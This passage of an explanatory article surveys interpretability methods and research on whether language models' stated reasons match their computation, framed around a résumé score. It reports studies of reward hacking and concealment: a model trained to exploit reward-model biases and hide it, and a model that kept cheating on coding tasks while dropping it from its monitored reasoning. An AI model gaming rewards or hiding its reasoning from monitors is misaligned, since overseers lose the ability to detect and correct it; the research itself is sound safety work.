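1. They trained a replacement network with 30 million features to imitate the original model's neurons.
2. For each prompt, they added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the original. Nobody can interpret these nodes. They also copied the original model's attention, which determines how much information each token takes from earlier ones.
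3. They calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered other features and the output, drew the result as a graph, and deleted everything that contributed little.
4. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They suppressed or added groups of features in the original model to see whether the graph had predicted the effect.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut that didn't depend on these steps. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The last result is strong evidence that the "Texas" features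 represented Texas, because it would be very surprising if they had represented something else.

Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their rough impression, and the examples they published are successes. They say that even in those examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

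A résumé score would be harder to explain than a sentence about Dallas. Because the method copies the model's attention without explaining it, a graph might show that information about the university reached the score, but not why the model took more information from the university's name than from the job titles. The work is also slow, and Šekrst and Geld note that each graph takes a great deal of human effort, while people use production models billions of times a day.

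### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in May, presents a method for describing an LLM's activations in ordinary English. The method uses three copies of the same LLM. The first processes a text as usual and supplies an activation. The second, the verbaliser, receives that activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short descriptions of it. The third, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the descriptions alone.

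Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction. The measure of success is

share of variation explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the share is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Descriptions can score well on this measure without being readable or true. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude and then penalised it for drifting too far from that style.

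The method has led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the model wrote anything in Russian, as though the user were a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. These examples are evidence of the fault whether or not the descriptions are reliable.

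Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them and changing the model's activations to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

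### The audit for a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested whether natural language autoencoders could help an auditor find out why a model behaves oddly. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented academic paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that grade an LLM's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an LLM agent, had to discover the motive behind all the odd behaviour.

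According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors using the method found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Auditors without the method succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive.

This is a clear improvement, but the auditors still failed at least about 85% of the time. The researchers had also made the task easier by reading activations from a layer where earlier work had located the motive. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned specific biases but not the general idea of exploiting them. An auditor investigating an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose. When auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the invented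 paper almost immediately, and the descriptions gave them no further advantage.

### Errors in the descriptions

Some of the descriptions are false. One description of the rhyming prompt quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which the prompt did not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were correct more often than specific details, and that statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. False statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to detect than invented quotations, which anyone can check against the original text.

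The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant as more training improved the reconstructions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the rate by having another LLM reward true statements and penalise false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that long training made descriptions less useful for some purposes, such as revealing when a book was written.

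Another worry is that the verbaliser might just reproduce the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbaliser couldn't have copied the word from the text, although it might have inferred it from the hints.

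### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without explaining what the activation does. Suppose a description states that an activation occurs at words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is softening bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might leave the reconstruction just as good. An intervention could show which claim was right, because the two claims imply different changes in the output.

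Other work supports this. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case in which a reconstruction depended on the wording of a claim even though the claim was false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) notes that training compares each description with a single activation, so it does not require the description to rule out other accounts of that activation.

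A defender could reply that the experiment with the rabbit and the mouse showed that the descriptions capture causes. Šekrst and Geld accept the result, but argue that the evidence came from the intervention, not from the quality of the reconstruction. That seems right, and it fits with how Anthropic uses the method to suggest hypotheses, which it then tests in other ways.

In the résumé example, a description might read "applicant has never managed a team, which lowers the score". The firm can check the claim about management experience against the résumé. But a good reconstruction provides almost no evidence that the lack of experience lowers the score, which is what the applicant wants to know.

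### Splitting up the parameters

The methods above describe activations. Parameter decomposition tries to split up the parameters that produce them. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables, and the method rewrites each table as a sum of simple pieces:

table ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece has two lists of numbers: V determines what the piece responds to, and U determines what it adds to the output. Suppose V is (1, 2) and U is (3, 1). To apply the piece, the model multiplies each incoming number by the matching number in V, adds up the results, and multiplies U by the total. If the incoming numbers are (1, 0), the total is 1 and the piece adds (3, 1). If they are (2, −1), the total is 0 and the piece adds nothing. The model therefore uses different pieces for different inputs.

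In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this method to a language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. To check that the other pieces were unnecessary, they removed them in many combinations, including some an algorithm chose to do as much damage as possible.

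The model only partly passed this check. After Bushnaq and colleagues removed the supposedly unnecessary pieces, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on how they removed them. When they searched longer for damaging combinations of pieces to remove, they found some that drastically changed the output. Still, they understood one piece well enough to edit it by hand and change how the model predicted emoticons.

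They also drew attribution graphs showing how the pieces interacted when the model chose a pronoun or closed a bracket. They warn that explaining such a graph is not the same as explaining the computation. An arrow shows how strongly one piece influenced another on a given input, but not the rule for how they combine. If an arrow connected "three years as a manager" to a higher score, that wouldn't mean six years would have twice the effect.

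The model in this study was less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to apply the method to larger models, but haven't yet shown that it works on them.

### Models built to be interpretable

Developers can also build a model so that part of its computation uses named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. The team created a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Just before the model chooses its output, it converts its activations into concepts and adds up their effects:

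score for a token = named concepts + unnamed features + remainder

In an invented example, the token "4" might have a score of 2.1, the sum of 1.2 from "limited experience", 0.5 from "gap in employment", 0.3 from unnamed features and 0.1 from the remainder. These numbers would be exact, unlike those in an attribution graph, because the model calculates the score by adding them. Someone could also weaken the "gap in employment" feature and see how the output changed.

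The concept layer appears to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so some of the gap may come from Steerling-8B's shorter training. When Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer at many scales, the layer made performance slightly worse, but the reduction didn't grow with scale. They haven't tested this on a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

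The exact sum also covers only the last step. An ordinary stack of layers before it still determines how strongly each concept is present. The applicant could learn that "limited experience" contributed 1.2 but not why the model considered six years limited.

### What a complete explanation would require

An explanation of a model can predict its outputs and still be wrong about how it works. One person might calculate 6 × 4 by adding six fours, while another remembers the answer from a multiplication table. Both get 24, but an explanation of how one got there doesn't fit the other. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) call matching the outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and matching the internal steps as well "explanatory faithfulness". They argue that explanations of a model's parts should also combine into an explanation of the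 whole that is as short as possible. In their view, current mechanistic methods only approximate faithfulness.

Gauderis and colleagues measure the trade-off between length and accuracy like this:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover what the model does

There may be no explanation of a large model that is accurate and complete yet short enough for a person to understand. A complete log of the arithmetic would need no corrections, but it is as long as the computation itself. An explanation such as "The applicant lacked experience" is short, but it would need enormous corrections to match what the model computed.

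A further problem is that researchers usually test replacement networks on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences and checked whether the 20 most active features stayed the same. With a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of the 20 unchanged in the worst layer. For the newer Gemma 2 2B, the figure was about 15. When an LLM rephrased the whole sentence, the figures fell to about 2 for GPT-2 and 10 for Gemma. In one example, the leading features for a request about culturing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture.

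Not all of these changes are errors. GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word replacements, so its internal processing had sometimes changed too. But an explanation of a model's decision about a résumé would be hard to rely on if it changed when the applicant wrote "headed a team" instead of "led a team".

Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification, which can prove a limit on how far a replacement network differs from the original for every input in a given range. They retrained GPT-2's autoencoder to make it more faithful, and the limit they could prove fell by about 90%. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the 20 leading features were guaranteed to survive rewording. Their method works on one layer at a time and can't yet handle a complete model.

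Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

### What experts could find out about the score of 4

Suppose the firm runs an open model on its own computers and gives a team of experts full access. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes free software that can draw attribution graphs for some open models. With luck, the graph for the token "4" links the university's name to features labelled "little-known institution", and those features to a lower score. The team suppresses these features and scores the résumé another 20 times. If the average rises from 4.1 to 5.8, the team has good evidence that the features lowered the score.

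The team couldn't claim that nothing else lowered it, because part of the computation would still be in error nodes or unlabelled features. This would be a serious limitation for a regulator who wanted proof that age played no part. Even if the team found no feature for age, the autoencoder might have missed one, or the model might have spread the information over several features.

Finding such a feature wouldn't prove discrimination either. Bazzani and Mossing had the small model Qwen3-8B predict the native language of people who had written essays in English. Its predictions were more accurate when based on descriptions of its own activations than on the essays themselves. A résumé scorer could similarly represent an applicant's native language without mentioning it, but the team would still need to intervene on that representation to find out whether it affected the score.

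The amount of computation required would also limit the investigation. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation. For a résumé of 1,000 tokens and a chain of thought of 2,000, describing every token's activation at just one layer would take 1.5 million tokens, so the experts would have to choose which parts to examine.

They might also find it easier to edit the résumé. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If the applicant asks whether a different university would have led to an interview, the team should change the university on the résumé and run the model again. The internal methods are more useful for suggesting changes that nobody had thought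 to test.

Most employers couldn't use any of these methods, because they would use a closed model through an interface that returns text and perhaps some token probabilities, but no parameters or activations. The developer could use them, and Anthropic already audits its models with natural language autoencoders before release. But it does this to find dangerous behaviour in the model as a whole, not to explain why one applicant scored 4. To investigate that score, the employer can change the résumé and run the model again, or ask the model for its reasons.

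## Are the reasons a model gives the ones it acted on?

The reasons a model gives are often partly right, but they can leave out the factor that decided the outcome. Debevoise draws a stronger conclusion, that a model's answer about why it produced an output is almost certainly inaccurate. Researchers have tested both the chain of thought a model writes before its answer and the explanation it gives afterwards.

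### Can a model have access to its own reasons?

Debevoise argues that an LLM isn't aware of its own decision-making, and that its training texts can't have taught it how it decides, because nobody fully understands how LLMs do so. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) makes a stronger argument. When the firm asks why the score was 4, the model runs again and predicts a suitable reply token by token, just as it did to produce the 4. Sarkar argues that if this second run has no access to the parameters and activations behind the score, the reply cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

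If a firm asks a model to explain a résumé score in the same conversation, the reply can draw on some of the activations from when the model scored the résumé. This is possible because attention lets each new token use numbers that the layers computed for earlier tokens. Even in a new conversation, the same parameters produce both the score and the explanation, so whatever makes the model favour certain universities could also affect what it writes about them. This doesn't show that models explain themselves accurately, but it means that experiments have to settle the question.

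A model's explanation can describe its mechanism or the facts that affected its answer. Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the model approximated the sum and another produced its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Debevoise is right about explanations of the mechanism. But a model could describe its mechanism wrongly and still correctly name the facts in the résumé that lowered the score. Researchers can check such an answer by changing those facts and running the model again.

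### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

A common way to test a chain of thought is to add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used this test. In one version, the correct option was A in every worked multiple-choice example in the prompt. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Cues like these lowered the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models almost never mentioned the cue in their reasoning, and justified the wrong answer on other grounds. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are now very old, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length before answering.

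In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models that did have such training. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as metadata that contained an answer. They looked at the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, because the hint had very probably influenced those answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

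The firm could easily create a similar situation by accident. For example, its software might leave a recruiter's note, "not a culture fit", in the text it sends to the model. The note could then lower the score from 6 to 4 while the chain of thought covers only the applicant's experience.

These tests measure what the reasoning omits. If a chain of thought leaves out the recruiter's note, its remarks about experience may still be true, because the note and the candidate's experience could both have lowered the score. The tests may also become less useful as models improve. If a model ignores a hint, researchers can't check whether it would have disclosed the hint's influence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the tests depend on models falling for tricks or making reasoning mistakes, which better models do less often.

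Training can make the omissions worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but learned to leave it out of its reasoning. They advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. A vendor that penalised its résumé scorer for writing about applicants' ages could end up with a scorer that still used age but no longer mentioned it. The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI reported in late 2026 that newer models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down.

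Researchers with access to a model's activations can compare its written reasoning with its computation. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) pick out the most informative tokens in each sentence of the reasoning and trace which internal features contributed to them. They then compare the structure of this computation with that of the written argument, and treat a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness. They report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets. However, the datasets' labels rely on observable signs of unfaithfulness, so they can't establish what happened inside the model.

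### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Hiring decisions provide some of the clearest evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit something important. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which applicants to interview. They used real résumés from the information technology sector and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

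With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. This happened in commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet as well as in open ones. When the models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, they justified their decisions in neutral terms, and nothing in the text revealed the bias.

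The influence of names would be hard to notice in any single case. Suppose a model selects 30 of 100 résumés for an interview under one set of names and 42 of the same 100 under another. The names changed the outcome for at least 12 résumés, and perhaps only 12. For the other 88, a chain of thought that discusses only skills and experience may be accurate. An applicant who receives one of these explanations can't tell whether the name changed the outcome, and neither can the firm unless it compares outcomes across many résumés.

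The decisions were still biased in another experiment, where Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). A college also suggests other things about an applicant, such as prestige and region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models responded to race.

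Karvonen and Marks found better evidence in the activations of the open models. Using a separate set of invented texts, they calculated the average activations for Black and for white people and used the difference as a direction for race. While a model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along that direction. For example, if the averages were 3 for one group and 1 for the other, they set the value to 2 for every résumé. This greatly reduced the effect of the college. Across all their tests, doing this for both race and gender reduced the differences to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1.

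Changing the models' representation of race changed their decisions, so that representation had almost certainly influenced the original decisions, even though the written reasoning didn't mention race. So in the running example, a chain of thought that criticises the applicant's experience is poor evidence that the university didn't affect the decision.

### Adding what a candidate lacked

A model can explain a rejection by naming something that was missing, such as management experience. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested such reasons by adding what was missing and asking the model again. The candidates were answer options in a quiz rather than job applicants, and each had a short profile.

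Llama 3.1 8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence with a year of death to that profile. The sentence was false, but the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing. The model now chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, on a season of Chilean football, the model kept its original choice.

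The irrelevant sentence is a control, because any change to a profile might affect the model's choice. Rastogi also added each sentence to the profile of an option that the model hadn't mentioned, to test whether it mattered which profile was changed. The table shows how often only one of the two sentences made the model choose the option it had criticised.

| Test | Only the missing fact changed the choice | Only the irrelevant sentence changed the choice |
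|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 |
| The first three models, six options | 32 | 15 |

In every test the missing fact had more effect than the irrelevant sentence, but only the result in the first row remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In roughly 350 of the approximately 380 questions behind that row, adding the missing fact had the same effect as adding the irrelevant sentence. This doesn't prove that the stated reasons were false, since an option can have several faults and fixing one may not be enough. For example, an applicant who lacks both a degree and management experience might still score 4 after gaining the experience.

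The clearest result concerned which profile a sentence was added to, rather than what the sentence said. With six options, there were 36 cases in which an irrelevant sentence changed the choice when Rastogi added it to the criticised profile but not when the same sentence went into the unmentioned one. The reverse happened in 9 cases. The criticised option was usually the runner-up, so a small change may have been enough to put it first. The missing facts also fitted their profiles more naturally than the irrelevant sentences did, which could explain some of the facts' effect. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

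In about 32% of the specific complaints, apparently from a pilot with three models and 40 questions, the model said something was missing from the profile when it was there. The firm can catch this kind of error without an experiment by checking the model's explanation against the résumé.

The six models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from about three independent families, so larger models may well do better. The measurement is also easy to get wrong. An early version of the software that read the models' answers sometimes recorded a rejected option as the model's choice. With that error, Rastogi would have reported six significant effects instead of four.

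### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues give the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model's stated reason for rejecting an applicant is lack of experience, a reader should expect a similar applicant with more experience to do better.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease or two employees who might be about to resign. The cases in a pair came from real data and usually differed in one or two details. A model decided the first case and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted its decision in the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as

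gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanations and 86% with them, the explanations have removed 30% of the errors, a gain of 0.3 (0.06 ÷ 0.20). A gain of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations misled the predictors.

Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, with gains between 11% and 37%. The predictors' accuracy itself rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The results were similar when they read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

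A model's explanation of its own decision seems to contain something specific to that model. Mayne and colleagues tested whether such explanations only express common sense. If most models treat chest pain as a sign of heart disease, for example, a guess that chest pain was the reason will usually be right. The researchers therefore had other models that had made the same decision explain it. These explanations were less useful for predicting the original model's behaviour, even when they came from stronger models.

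But even the best explanations left almost two thirds of the errors in place, and some did harm. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 was given a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. It chose straight, on the principle that one shouldn't intervene when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may explain some of these reversals, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

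An applicant told to get more experience could be misled in the same way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, however useful it looks.

Mayne and colleagues also looked at which details the models explained badly. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the two people being compared differed in education, and 1.25 times as likely if they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. They conclude that the explanations fail mostly because relevant considerations are hard to put into words, not because the models are trying to hide social bias. This doesn't contradict the hiring study, in which Karvonen and Marks found a moderate difference between groups across many résumés. Their prompts were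 designed to be realistic, while the income task listed each person's race and sex openly in a short description.

Other tests have given less consistent results. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that self-explanations can't generally be trusted. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt some of the tests. Many rely on a model handling similar inputs similarly, but removing a comma can change an LLM's answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision it is supposed to explain. A single changed output therefore doesn't prove that an explanation was false, which is another reason for the firm to repeat its tests and include irrelevant changes for comparison.

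### General statements about behaviour

The firm might also ask its model a more general question, such as how often an applicant's race would affect its scores. Models answer such questions much less accurately. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, including tests of demographic bias, giving in to pressure from users, and lying. They then had each model predict how often it would behave in each way in different situations.

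Blandfort and Pawar used correlations to compare the models' predictions about themselves with their behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The average correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they had the exact test questions. But when the models had the same questions and were asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves were also at least as good a guide to a model's behaviour as its own predictions, with a correlation of 0.35.

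The models' answers therefore seem to reflect a general picture of how AI assistants behave. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. If the firm's model states that it ignores race, this is very weak evidence that it does.

These results are compatible with Mayne and colleagues' more favourable ones because the tasks differ. Explaining a decision about one patient, with all the details in view, may be much easier than estimating how often a behaviour would occur across many situations.

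### Training models to report their weights

If models are poor at describing themselves, training may help. To test this, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 characters, whose preferences the models couldn't have guessed. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. A random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute determined his choices, so he was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 of his choices but not the weights.

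After this training, the models chose much as Macbeth would. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, Plunkett and colleagues asked how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the weights they reported and the weights their choices revealed was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from the models without fine-tuning had almost no relationship to the fine-tuned models' weights, so common sense can't explain the result.

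Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result they cite for people on this kind of task. The reports were still far from exact, since a correlation of 0.75 means that the reported weights account for about 56% of the variation in the revealed ones, compared with 25% for a correlation of 0.5 (0.5² = 0.25).

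The training also improved the models' reports about choices for new characters, whose weights nobody had instilled. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is more relevant to the résumé scorer, because its weights would also come from ordinary training. A vendor could estimate the scorer's revealed weights from thousands of decisions and then train it to report them. But choosing between flats with five numbered attributes is much simpler than judging a résumé, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement carried over to other kinds of internal process.

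### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with openly available models, which let them look inside the network for the cause of accurate reports. They trained the models only on choices, never on reports.

The largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned to follow the characters' preferences long before it could accurately report its weights. After 1,000 training steps, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with those preferences, but the correlation between its reported and revealed weights was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. None of the smaller Qwen3 models trained this way learned to report their weights accurately, though they chose almost as well. In two of them, the reported weights tended to be the opposite of the revealed ones, which Atkinson and colleagues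 can't explain. A model can therefore base its decisions on a factor without being able to name it.

Atkinson and colleagues also found that the accurate version stored information about the preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. They located it by removing the changes made by fine-tuning, a few layers at a time. They suggest that the processing that turns information into words can use the preferences only if they are available early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model. The model then reported its weights much more accurately than when they trained every layer.

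They also compared which parts of the fine-tuned changes mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. They used 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported accurately. On a scale where 1 means the same parts mattered to the same degree for both tasks, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. When only the parts that mattered most for one task were switched on, the accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect on the other task.

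This suggests that the accurate reports and the choices had a common cause inside the model. If the method worked more widely, an auditor could use it to judge whether a model's account of itself was trustworthy, without checking the account. But the scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlap, so the method can compare groups of models but can't establish whether a particular model is accurate. Atkinson and colleagues tested it only on simple preferences that they had added to the models.

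### Introspection or a learned fact?

Introspection means accurate self-report caused by the internal state or process it describes. By that definition, the reports Atkinson and colleagues studied are good candidates. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the report must depend on information that isn't available from the input alone, and the model must represent its own internal states as such, not just be affected by them.

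They consider Plunkett and colleagues' experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but argue that it doesn't meet their second condition. While learning to choose as Macbeth would, the model may also have learned facts about him, such as that he dislikes high ceilings. It could then recall these facts when asked about the weights, without examining how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues raise the same possibility.

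Atkinson and colleagues found that the same parts of the network mattered for both the choices and the reports, which makes it less likely that the two come from entirely separate sources. But a single stored preference could affect both, even if the model did nothing to monitor its own decisions. Singh and colleagues would probably not count that as introspection.

A learned fact might be good enough for the rejected applicant if it is true. A correct report that the model gives great weight to universities is useful, however the model came to produce it. But such a fact describes a general tendency, and the score of 4 may have had an unusual cause, such as a misread date. To explain that score, the report would have to depend on what happened when the model read the applicant's résumé.

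Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report what is happening inside them during a particular run. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a text in capital letters, subtracted its activations on an ordinary text, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey had told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" this way and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything that could have given the concept away, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own text. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent the other details they report.

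Singh and colleagues doubt that the models were detecting the injection itself. They reproduced the basic result with two open models, then added a condition in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. The models often reported an injected thought here too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

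Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters whether their activations had been altered. Across more than 78,000 measurements, their answers were no better than guesses. The activations of two of the models did contain this information, since a simple classifier that read them was right 75% and 96% of the time. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned for the task gave almost perfect answers. One model without this fine-tuning always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but stated less confidence in it when its activations had changed.

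In the hiring study, too, the models' activations contained information about race that influenced decisions and never appeared in the written reasoning. An altered activation is very different from a reason for a low score, but in both cases researchers learned more by examining or changing the activations than by reading what the model wrote about itself.

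## Can testing from outside show which factors drove a decision?

Testing from outside can show which changes to a résumé would have changed its score. It doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself, and it works even with a closed model. Turning the results into a short list of reasons is harder, because factors can depend on each other and the results depend on exactly what the firm changes.

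### Changing one fact at a time

In a counterfactual test, the firm changes one fact in the résumé, keeps everything else the same and scores both versions. In the earlier example, the original résumé averaged 4.1 over 20 runs. Adding three years of management raised the average to 4.2, and changing the university raised it to 6.3. To tell whether chance could explain these differences, the firm needs to know how much scores vary between runs. If they typically differ from their average by 0.8, the typical random error in the difference between two averages of 20 runs is

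√(0.8² ÷ 20 + 0.8² ÷ 20) ≈ 0.25

The rise of 0.1 could easily be due to chance, but the rise of 2.2 almost certainly isn't. The firm would need about 500 runs of each version to be reasonably confident that an effect as small as 0.1 was real.

As in Rastogi's tests, the firm should also try an irrelevant edit, such as replacing chess with cycling in the list of hobbies. If that raises the score by 1.5, the result for the university is weaker evidence that the university influenced the score.

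An LLM keeps no memory of earlier runs unless software supplies one. A firm can therefore vary details of an application, such as the university, and have the LLM score thousands of versions, as long as the firm still has access to the same model. Nobody can test a recruiter this way, because a recruiter who has just rejected an applicant remembers the file and can't make a fresh decision on a second reading.

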